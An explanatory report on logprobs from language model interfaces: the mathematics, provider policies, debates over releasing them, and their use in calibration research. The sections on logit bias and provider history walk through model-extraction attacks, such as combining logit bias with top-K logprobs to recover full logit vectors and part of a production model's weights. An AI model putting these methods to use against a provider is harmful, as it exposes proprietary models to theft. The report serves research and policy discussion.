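# Token probabilities from language models: the benefits and risks of giving them to outside users

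## What a token probability is and how an interface returns it

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The software picks one piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The model therefore computes probabilities at every step, whether or not the company shows them to outside users.

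Most people who build on these models reach them through an interface. Their program sends text to the provider, the company that runs the model, and gets a response back. The provider decides whether the response includes the probabilities, a few of them, or only the finished text. Researchers and software developers want the probabilities because they contain a good deal of information that the text leaves out. Providers worry, among other things, that a competitor could use the probabilities to copy a model or learn how it works inside.

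### One step of generation

Tokens are pieces of text, often whole words or parts of words. A model has a fixed list of them, called its vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts the usual vocabulary size, V, between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand. Its rules of thumb are four bytes of text per token and 1.25 tokens per word.

Suppose a user sends the words "The cat slept on the". The server splits them into tokens and runs these through a neural network, which produces a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The length d is the hidden width. To get from h to a score for each token, the server multiplies h by the output matrix W, a table of weights with V rows and d columns, one row per token. The resulting scores are the logits, z = Wh. For a sense of scale, Qwen3.5-4B, a small Chinese model with public weights, has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and a hidden width of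 2,560 in the tables that Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, compiled. Its output matrix alone holds 636 million weights, about 16% of the model. (That d is so much smaller than V restricts which combinations of logits a model can produce, and much of the dispute over secrecy turns on this.)

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

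p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

Take a toy model with only four tokens in its vocabulary and logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 | −0.44 |
| couch | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 | −1.44 |
| floor | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 | −2.44 |
| roof | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | −3.44 |

The exponentials add up to 31.19, so the probability of "sofa" is 20.09 divided by 31.19, or 0.644. The server draws a token at random using these probabilities, so it picks "sofa" roughly two times in three and "roof" about once in thirty-one. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the process with a new hidden vector.

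The last column gives the logprob, the natural logarithm of the probability, which is what most interfaces return. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google guide for developers, shows a model labelling a lukewarm restaurant review. "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004.

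Dong reads a logprob near 0 as high confidence, which is reasonable for a task with three fixed labels but less so for open text. A token probability measures how likely the next token is, and the model's confidence in a fact can be spread over several wordings. In the toy example, no token has a probability above 0.644, but "sofa" and "couch" mean the same thing and their probabilities add up to 0.881.

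### What the logprobs leave out, and what temperature does

Adding 10 to every logit in the table does not change the probabilities, because each exponential and the total all grow by a factor of e^10, which cancels. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, write this as softmax(q + s**1**) = softmax(q), where q is the vector of logits, s is any number and **1** is a vector of ones. A user who has all four logprobs can work out that the logit of "sofa" is 3 higher than that of "roof", because −0.44 minus −3.44 is 3, but cannot tell whether the logits were 3, 2, 1, 0 or 13, 12, 11, 10.

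The usual remedy, which *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) adopts, is to subtract the average logprob from each logprob. Here that gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, whatever the average of the original logits was. In exact arithmetic, logprobs reveal logits only up to a shared shift, though Chen and Gong found that rounding on real machines can leak the shift. For most purposes the loss hardly matters, since in exact arithmetic the shift has no effect on what the model writes.

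Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the probabilities. The server does this with a setting called temperature, T, dividing every logit by T before it applies softmax. At T = 0.5 the gaps between the toy logits double, and the probabilities become 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002. At T = 2 the gaps halve, and the probabilities flatten to 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, and at exactly 0 servers commonly choose the token with the highest logit every time. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, lists an allowed range of 0 to 2.

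Temperature makes a returned logprob ambiguous. If a user asks for text at T = 0.5 and gets "sofa", the logprob beside it could be −0.44, computed from the original logits, or −0.145, computed from the temperature-adjusted probabilities the server used to pick the token. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, returns the original logprobs by default, but the server's operator can switch it to return the adjusted ones, or logits of either kind. The original values are normally the right ones for studying a model, while the adjusted ones are needed to work out how likely a particular output was.

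### The probability of a whole string

The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the earlier tokens. If the model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.644, then a full stop 0.5, and then the special token that ends the text 0.9, the continuation "sofa." has probability 0.644 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.29. The product has to include the end token, as *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) explains. Without it, the result is the probability that the text begins this way.

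Products like this shrink quickly as tokens are added. A hundred tokens at 0.644 each have a joint probability of less than one in 10^19. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of manageable size (−0.44 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −1.24 for the short example), which is one reason interfaces return logprobs. Longer strings still score lower because they have more tokens, so researchers often divide the sum by the number of tokens. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, is e raised to minus this average logprob, or about 1.5 for the short example.

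Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one sequence of tokens, but the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. Vieira and colleagues count 78 for "Hello, world" in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The text's true probability is the sum over all of them. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing such sums exactly is #P-hard, which makes it infeasible in practice for long texts. The standard split tends to hold most of the probability, and *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) calls it a reasonable approximation. However, Vieira and colleagues found that on four open models, a text's estimated probability rose noticeably when they also counted other splits.

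Their more alarming example is a prompt that ends in a space. Given "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.98 to "one" as the next word. Adding a space to the end of the prompt lowers that probability to 0.0000005. GPT-2's usual token for "one" in mid-sentence includes the space before it, so a prompt that already ends in a space forces an unusual split into tokens. The added space doesn't change what the model has learned about the proverb, but a careless measurement that included it would understate the probability of "one" by a factor of about two million.

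Reasoning models write out a reasoning trace before they answer, so the probability of the final answer depends on the one trace that preceded it. By contrast, *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) defines the answer's overall probability as a sum over every trace that could have led to it. The trace has often determined the answer before the answer begins. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found that in models that handle both images and text, the answer's token probabilities then reflect agreement with the trace more than doubt about whether the answer is right.

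### What an interface can return

A provider can release this information in five forms. From the least revealing to the most:

1. Text only. The user gets "sofa" and no numbers. Asking again and again gives a rough estimate, since in 1,000 requests "sofa" should turn up about 644 times, give or take 15. For rare tokens this is hopeless: one with a probability of one in a million takes about a million requests to appear once.
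2. The sampled token's logprob. The user gets "sofa" and −0.44, and can infer only that all the other tokens share the remaining 0.356.
3. Top-K logprobs. With K = 2 the user sees "sofa" at −0.44 and "couch" at −1.44. The other 0.119 is the hidden tail mass, and the user cannot tell how it divides between "floor" and "roof", or that those are the tokens in question.
4. The full vector. The user gets a logprob for every token in the vocabulary, and with it every difference between logits.
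5. Public weights. Anyone can download the model and compute the full vector for any text, and can also read the hidden vector and the output matrix, or alter them.

The full vector is much longer than a top-K list, because OpenAI caps K at 20 and vocabularies can run to 100,000 tokens or more. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) knew of no commercial service that returned the complete set of logits. Finlayson and colleagues suppose that providers hold back full outputs mainly because they are large and costly to send, and perhaps also to prevent abuse. At four bytes per number, a full vector for Qwen3.5-4B takes up almost a megabyte per generated token, compared with about four bytes for the token's text. Someone running a model with public weights on their own machine avoids the cost of sending this data, and in vLLM a setting of −1 returns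 the full vector.

vLLM returns the sampled token's logprob even when that token is not among the K most likely, so a request for K logprobs can return K + 1.

A provider can offer prompt scoring and logit bias as separate features alongside most of these forms, and both change how much the forms reveal.

Prompt scoring returns the model's probabilities for text that the user supplies. Interfaces usually return probabilities only for text the model generates, so a user who sees only the sampled token's logprob would need 31 requests on average to get the value for "roof". With prompt scoring, the user submits "The cat slept on the roof" and reads −3.44 at the last position. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary would slowly recover the full vector. Prompt scoring also shows how much probability the model assigns to an entire document, which the user could not learn by sampling.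 NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, part of the manual for its model-serving software TensorRT LLM, describes an option of this kind that returns the logits for the prompt, and gives scoring the prompt's likelihood as a use for it.

Logit bias lets the user add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the server samples. OpenAI's page gives a range of −100 to 100, with the extremes in effect banning or forcing a token. Developers use the setting to steer output, such as by limiting a model to "yes" or "no". It can also reveal the logprobs of tokens that the interface would otherwise leave out. Suppose the interface returns the top two logprobs, computed after the bias, and the user adds 10 to "roof". The logits become 3, 2, 1 and 10, and the response lists "roof" at about −0.001 and "sofa" at about −7.001. "Roof" is 7 above "sofa", so subtracting the bias of 10 puts it 3 below. Since "sofa"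 has a logprob of −0.44 without any bias, that of "roof" must be −3.44. Carlini and colleagues use this comparison with a reference token to recover whole vectors, several tokens per request.

A user can still learn the logprob of "roof" if the interface computes logprobs before applying the bias, as vLLM does by default. The bias still makes "roof" the sampled token, and the interface returns its original logprob with it. Even a user who sees only text can find the difference between the logits of "sofa" and "roof" by repeating the request with different biases. At temperature 0, the output changes from "sofa" to "roof" once the bias on "roof" passes 3, so the two logits differ by 3.

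## Who releases probabilities, who withholds them, and why

OpenAI and Google both returned logprobs to ordinary customers, but cut back on them between 2023 and 2026. Their documentation doesn't explain why, so the arguments for and against providing them come mostly from researchers and developers. The table lists what users could get, as far as the companies' documents and users' own tests show.

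| Model | What an ordinary user can get |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | Logprobs for up to 20 tokens per position |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | None |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Logprobs with reasoning off, though requests for alternatives sometimes fail |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI) | Apparently logprobs with reasoning off, none with it on |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | None |
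| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Up to 20 per position, until a retirement date of 16 October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.x (Google) | None, after a period in which preview versions returned them |
| Gemini 4 (Google) | Unclear |
| Claude (Anthropic) | None at any time |
| Open-weight models on the user's own machine | The full vector |

### OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI stopped letting users combine prompt scoring with logprobs, so they could no longer see the model's probabilities for their own text. In March 2024 the company also restricted the use of logit bias together with logprobs. That combination recovers the logprob of "roof" in the toy example, and Carlini and colleagues had used it to extract part of a production model's weights. Finlayson and colleagues point out that users can still recover full vectors from text alone, but the method is extremely slow, and they write that OpenAI appeared to rely on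 that slowness for protection.

The next restriction came with reasoning models. Users in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* report that no OpenAI reasoning model has returned logprobs, starting with the first, o1-preview. One user had relied on logprobs to judge how far to trust a model's answers from retrieved documents, and lost that check when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Requests for logprobs from these models return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

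From GPT-5.1 on, developers could turn reasoning off, and doing so restored logprobs. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, from March 2026, a user tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 and got the sampled token's logprob from all four. Logprobs for alternative tokens were less dependable. GPT-5.1 returned up to five, while the other three models returned a server error when the user asked for two. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but an error from its mini version. In a thread from January, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got an empty list whenever the request also required the answer in a fixed format. These failures look more like neglect than policy because, as one of the testers remarked, a deliberate ban would come with a message refusing permission, and OpenAI has such a message.

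OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprobs settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept "none", which implies that users can still get logprobs from them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in the guide, always reason, so users cannot get logprobs from them under this rule. (The guide does not cover the later GPT-6.2 Astra.) Some older models still provide logprobs. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that GPT-4.1 nano accepts a request for 20. Anyone who wants logprobs from OpenAI therefore has to use an older or weaker model, or one with its reasoning turned off.

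### Google

Google, by contrast, at first expanded access to logprobs. Early on, access was so limited that a developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached a daily limit after three requests. On 16 July 2025 Dong announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers, with up to 20 alternatives for each token.

Access to Gemini's logprobs remained erratic. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a user who had been trying to get them for almost a year said the feature had worked only on Vertex AI, then on both of Google's interfaces, then on neither. Another user reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that a newer interface lacked the settings. By April 2026, developers posting in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had lost logprobs overnight for the preview versions of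 Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

A developer posting as J_Kvt on Google's forum asked, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether the lack of logprobs was a bug or a decision. The reply, in August 2026, was "WAI" ("working as intended"), and it confirmed that Gemini 3.X models no longer return logprobs. It gave no reason and did not address whether they might come back. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* already listed 16 October 2026 as the retirement date for the main 2.5 models.

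It is less clear whether Gemini 4 offers logprobs. Three versions reached general availability on Google's cloud platform in November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud's migration guide tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove temperature and several other settings, but does not mention logprobs. This omission does not show that logprobs are back, because the guide's advice on Gemini 3, where Google had withdrawn them, does not mention them either. The August 2026 version of a Japanese page on generation settings, Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ* ("content generation parameters"), may contain leftover text about logprobs. It introduces a group of advanced settings as ones that return detailed information about tokens or control variability, but then describes only the random seed.

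### Anthropic and open-weight models

According to an essay on interface restrictions from the technology publisher O'Reilly, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has never returned logprobs, and OpenAI provides none for GPT-5 models. The claim about OpenAI was true of the original GPT-5, but the users' tests contradict it for later versions with reasoning off.

The developer's policy matters much less for open-weight models, since users can run them themselves. The O'Reilly essay attributes much of the popularity among researchers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, to this kind of openness. A customer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company still depends on that company's interface, but can look for another host if it returns only text.

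### What the companies have said about their reasons

Companies have said very little about why they withhold logprobs specifically. The closest to a stated motive is OpenAI's explanation for withholding other information. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to publish the model's size, hardware or training method, citing the "competitive landscape and safety implications of large-scale systems". *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) quotes the passage as an example of a company guarding its intellectual property. The passage shows that OpenAI considers architecture worth hiding, and logprobs can reveal some architecture, but OpenAI did not make that connection there.

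Reasoning does not make the numbers impossible to produce, since a reasoning model still computes them for every token of its answer.

Providers cut other controls alongside logprobs. OpenAI lists temperature among the settings to remove from GPT-6 requests. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released on 21 July 2026, ignores temperature and rejects requests in which the developer writes the opening of the model's reply, according to the release notes in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* feed. Anthropic stopped letting developers write that opening with its Claude 4.6 models. Google gives a reason for the temperature change, stating in its Google Cloud guide that the newer models manage their own sampling for the best results.

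The companies may be restricting logprobs to make it harder for outsiders to study or copy their models, or they may be simplifying their products for customers who never use these settings. OpenAI's March 2024 change supports the first explanation, since it affected the exact combination of features that an attack had used. But OpenAI continued to return logprobs from GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, which is odd if its main concern is copying, unless it is concerned only about copies of the reasoning. The public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the two companies may have had different reasons.

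### The case for releasing them to everyone

Finlayson and colleagues are unusual among advocates of release because their paper shows how much logprobs reveal about a model. They found that a customer could use logprobs to estimate a model's hidden width and to obtain a signature that identifies the model and changes when the provider alters it. They nevertheless prefer to see this as a benefit, because customers build on a model they can't inspect and the provider can replace it without telling them. A signature lets customers detect the change and gives an honest provider a way to earn their trust.

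They also argue that the harm is small. Knowing the hidden width does not let a competitor recover the whole output matrix or improve its own model. Copying a model from its outputs and reconstructing hidden prompts are more serious, but in their view attackers could already do both, and the new methods only make them more efficient. This last point seems the weakest in the argument, because the cost of an attack often protects a provider. In the same paper, they write that their shortcut makes it feasible to recover full vectors without logprobs by reducing the number of requests needed.

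A second group of advocates cares about science. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, separate three problems with research on closed models, by which they mean systems that return only text:

- The provider may change the model between experiments, or retire it. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% from March to June 2023.
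- The model sits inside a larger product, with hidden instructions, filters and perhaps web search, so a researcher can't tell which part produced a result.
- The interface leaves out information that the experiment needs, including the probabilities.

Their example of the third problem is medical diagnosis. A doctor would want to know how confident a model is in its first suggestion, and most methods for estimating this use the probabilities of its output. The doctor could instead ask the model to write down how likely each diagnosis is. But Michaelov and colleagues point out that the number it writes may not match the probability it computed, because a model has no direct access to its own output distribution.

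They accept that a closed model is good enough for some purposes, such as showing that a certain behaviour is possible at all, or producing candidate solutions that someone can check. For most others they want open weights, which is a much larger demand than logprobs. If OpenAI returned the full vector for every model tomorrow, that would solve the third problem and leave the second untouched. (It would help with the first, since signatures of the kind that Finlayson and colleagues describe can show that a model has changed, though they can't bring the old version back.)

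Developers have a more practical complaint. The O'Reilly essay calls logprobs one of the most useful signals of a model's confidence because they show developers when two possible answers are almost equally likely. It argues that returning logprobs costs providers almost nothing, so withholding them is a policy choice, and one that affects safety now that people use these models in medicine and law. The essay asks providers to return at least the top 20 logprobs at every position, including in the reasoning trace, and warns that developers who can't get them from closed models may switch to open ones.

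Google made much the same case when it launched the feature. Dong suggested that developers send a classification to a human reviewer when the top two logprobs are close, or accept it automatically only when its probability passes a threshold such as 90%. The guide also used the average logprob of an answer to measure how well retrieved documents supported it. Developers who built any of these checks on Gemini 2.5 lose them when they move to Gemini 3.

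These advocates want different things. Finlayson and colleagues see no need to change the interfaces of early 2024, which offered a handful of logprobs and a logit bias setting. The essay calls for 20 logprobs, and Michaelov and colleagues want access to model weights. None of them asks a commercial provider to send the full vector with every token.

### The case for withholding them

The companies have not publicly argued for withholding logprobs, so the best arguments for it come from people who mostly want more access and are trying to be fair to the other side.

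Its first argument is that logprobs give users more information per request. In the toy example from the previous section, a user with logprobs learns in one request that "sofa" has a logprob of −0.44. A user who sees only text has to count how often "sofa" appears, and needs about 22,000 requests before the typical error falls to 0.005, the precision of that figure. The gap is also large on real systems. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering one full vector takes 20,000 requests with the top five logprobs and a logit bias, compared with 800,000 with the bias alone.

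This matters for distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The O'Reilly essay concedes that without logprobs, distillation takes longer and the new model learns less from each example. It grants the concern some merit but rejects it as a reason to remove the feature. A defender of withholding could fairly reply that the delay is valuable. A leading model keeps its advantage only until the next one arrives, so slowing imitators protects a good part of what the provider sells.

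Bucknall and Trager noted in 2023 that others can imitate a model cheaply by training on its text alone. Withholding logprobs therefore makes copying less efficient but does not prevent it, and the size of the effect has to be measured.

Another argument for withholding probabilities is that a provider can't easily foresee which pair of features will together expose information about its model, and it can't take that information back. Logit bias and logprobs each look harmless alone, but together they exposed full vectors and part of a model's weights. Finlayson and colleagues observe that once one person has worked out a model's signature, anyone can publish and reuse it. Bucknall and Trager make a related point that dangerous capabilities are hard to contain after they have spread. They add that even a model's size can give competitors a target. On this view, a cautious provider should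 return only what its customers clearly need, and most customers write chat applications that need only text.

The loss to research may also be smaller than it sounds. Researchers who test what models can do told Bucknall and Trager that people could still do plenty of useful work with only prompts and responses. But some expected this to change as models became more capable, and the interviews are now three years old.

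The argument from unforeseen attacks applies to every interface feature, so it can't by itself justify removing logprobs and keeping another feature. In the known case, providers could choose which feature to remove. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that removing logit bias would stop the recovery of full vectors even if the logprobs stayed, because no known method worked without it. Developers would then have lost a useful way of steering text. A provider that instead removes logprobs and keeps logit bias is still open to the slow attack.

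### The case for graded access

A third group would give ordinary users little access and vetted researchers more. Bucknall and Trager, who set out the fullest version, propose that providers build a separate "research API" through which trusted researchers with relevant projects could view logits, choose how the model samples, and train it further. Each researcher would get only the access their project requires.

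Their evidence is a survey of 66 papers on AI safety, dating from 2020 to early 2023, and interviews with 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used only models that their own organisation had built. Of the 18 by academics, one did, while ten relied on open-source models. Seven interviewees, all academics, told them that access often decides which projects they take up. One described whole projects that their laboratory had dropped for this reason. In the survey, research on robustness, which studies how models cope with unusual or hostile input, leaned on token probabilities more than other areas did. (It also had only seven papers, so this is a hint at most.)

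Stein-Perlman (2024), in *AI labs can boost external safety research*, lists logprobs among the things that leading companies could share with safety researchers, along with early access, models without filters, and activations (the intermediate numbers inside a network). According to the post, Anthropic had by then given deep access to one outside researcher. Google DeepMind had released the weights of its smaller Gemma models but gave no deep access to its best ones, and the entries for Microsoft and xAI read "Nothing". Stein-Perlman refers readers to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024). That paper argues for the claim in its title, but it covers formal audits, in which an outsider assesses a model's risks on behalf of the public or a regulator, rather than research in general.

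Graded access is attractive because the benefits and the dangers come largely from different people. A modest number of research teams could do much of the valuable science, and a provider can learn who they are and limit how much data they collect. Copying a model requires a very large number of responses, often collected by customers whose purposes the provider doesn't know.

Someone has to decide who counts as a researcher, though, and a company has an interest in who examines its product. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge this problem and suggest giving the decisions to a board independent of the company's own research. They admit that fair criteria would be difficult to write.

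They do not address a further objection, which is that graded access does little to help customers detect when a provider has quietly swapped its model, the purpose Finlayson and colleagues care about most. A customer who suspects a swap needs probabilities from the service they pay for, because the provider could be running a different model on a separate interface for researchers. Scientists who want others to repeat their experiments have a similar worry, since only vetted teams could get the probabilities needed to check the results.

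### The questions that divide the positions

All three camps accept that probabilities contain more information than text, but they disagree on eight questions about what people can do with that information.

1. What can researchers measure with probabilities that they can't measure with text? If careful prompting and repeated sampling get most of the way there, withholding costs science little.
2. How much do vocabulary size and the output layer shape the numbers? Researchers who compare models need to know whether a difference in probabilities reflects what the models have learned or how their developers built them.
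3. Can customers use probabilities to check which model a provider is serving? The accountability argument depends on this, and so does the objection that vetted access leaves customers out.
4. How much of a model's weights do probabilities expose, and does restricting logit bias deal with the problem?
5. How much easier do probabilities make distillation? A small gain over text would remove the main commercial reason for withholding them.
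6. Do probabilities reveal hidden prompts, or private text from a model's training data? Here the people at risk include third parties who never agreed to anything.
7. Do probabilities help people misuse a model, and does withholding them achieve much when models with public weights are available?
8. Could a provider return fewer tokens, add noise, or vet its users, and keep most of the benefit at a fraction of the risk?

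## What researchers can measure with probabilities

A researcher who sees only text has to estimate probabilities by counting how often each answer appears, which takes a very large number of responses when the answer is rare. Suppose a model writes a particular sentence in one response out of a million. The chance of missing it in n responses is (1 − 0.000001)^n, so the researcher needs about 3 million responses to be 95% sure of seeing the sentence even once, and about 100 million to measure its frequency with a typical error of 10%. Prompt scoring gives the sentence's probability in a single pass.

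A sampling run that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Three million responses without the sentence suggest that its probability is below one in a million, but they can't show how far below. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of probabilities of 10^−10 and 10^−20, which look the same in any sample of practical size.

Many useful measurements don't involve rare answers, though, and for those the case for probabilities is closer.

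### Scoring answers the researcher supplies

In many experiments, researchers write two pieces of text and compare the probabilities a model gives them. Michaelov and colleagues use the example of a camper who has forgotten a pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" would be an unusual but workable filling, while "water" is impossible. A model that gives "leaves" the higher probability has learned something about the physical world, even if it gives "clothes" a higher probability than either. Linguists test a model's grammar the same way, by pairing a correct sentence with a copy that contains one small error.

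The text-only substitute that takes the fewest requests is to show the model both versions and ask which is better. This takes one request, but it also tests how well the model answers questions about language. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so it could bias a comparison between commercial and open models towards the commercial ones. Sampling keeps the original test but requires far more responses. If "leaves" had a probability of one in 1,000 and "water" one in 100,000, the researcher would need about 300,000 responses to be reasonably sure of seeing "water" at least once, compared with two requests for prompt scoring.

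Researchers use perplexity to compare models on a type of writing, and related scores help them detect text that a model has memorised. They have no practical way to estimate perplexity from a model's text output alone, because a model will almost never reproduce a whole page of an unfamiliar document by chance. Commercial interfaces support perplexity measurement less well than other uses of probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from AI21 Labs, that returns probabilities for tokens the user chooses.

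### Calibration

People who build medical or legal tools on a model want to know how far to trust each answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition of a trustworthy confidence score. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence p, a fraction p are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

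Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with confidence 0.9 and gets 80 right, then answers another 100 with confidence 0.6 and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the error is 0.075.

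A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The model in the example gets 0.64. A model can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones. For instance, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the mistakes.

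Base models, which are trained only to predict text, are often well calibrated even though nobody trained them to be. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a 70% probability on each of a set of questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the 70% would improve its predictions, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. The researchers tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. Base models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated. Instruction-tuned models, which companies have trained further to follow requests, were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

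These researchers calculated their confidence scores from text alone. They sampled many answers to each question, used another model to group the ones that meant the same thing, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence score. This method handles different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", better than a token probability does, but it requires many responses to every question.

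### Logprobs against stated and sampled confidence

A user without logprobs can ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, or ask the question several times and see how often the answers agree. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares these methods on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, using four classification tasks such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

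| Source of the confidence score | Needs logprobs? | AUROC (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | Yes | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0× |
| Stated confidence | No | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7× |
| Two guesses, each with a stated confidence | No | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3× |
| Agreement among four responses | No | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0× |
| Average stated confidence over four responses | No | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8× |
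| Stated confidence, weighted by digit probabilities | Yes | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7× |

Logprobs alone do worse here on both measures than asking the model. They cost less, but a developer who cares about accuracy would probably pay more to ask the model.

These averages don't show how coarse stated confidence can be. On the film reviews, the model stated only eight different values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. A developer who wants to accept only the safest labels therefore has very few thresholds to choose from, and would have to reject 39.7% of the labels to reach 98% accuracy.

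The last method in the table is designed to fix this. When the model writes "95%", the software also reads the probabilities of the digits it could have written instead. If the first digit was 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second was certain to be 5, the confidence becomes 92%. With these finer confidences, the developer reaches 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers. On a measure of how accuracy improves as the developer rejects more answers, this method scored 0.736, about the same as averaging four stated confidences (0.734), at a quarter of the cost.

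The ranking of methods also depends on how researchers measure them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probabilities. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 combinations. After the bare question, the token score had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. After the prompt that had produced the answer, the token score rose to 0.757. Which method scored better changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, by a margin that was unlikely to be due to chance.

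This result favours logprobs slightly more than it may seem to, because an interface that returns logprobs with a generated answer calculates them using the prompt that produced it, the condition in which the token score did best. Prompt scoring is riskier because a researcher who scores the same answer after a different prompt can get a very different number. In these experiments, the average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt.

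Stated and token confidence also seem to measure different things. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), summaries of the answer's logprobs explained only 4.9% of the variation in the model's stated confidence. This may be why combining the two helps.

A sceptic can object that companies now train almost every model on human preferences, which makes token probabilities less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that such training significantly degrades their calibration. One possible explanation is that the model learns to concentrate on the answer people prefer and neglects others that may be correct.

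The objection is right about calibration but weaker on ranking. Kim and Kang's models were all instruction-tuned, and after the original prompt their token scores were overconfident in all 20 combinations. Those scores still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than stated confidence did. A developer can often correct the calibration with labelled examples. If answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right 80% of the time, the software can report 0.8 instead. The developer has to repeat this whenever the model or the type of question changes.

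### Flagging errors

The case for logprobs is stronger when a model checks an answer and replies with a single word. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tested three open models on problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and MATH, a set of harder ones. Each model solved the problems, then judged its own solutions by answering YES or NO. The researchers compared these one-word answers with the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

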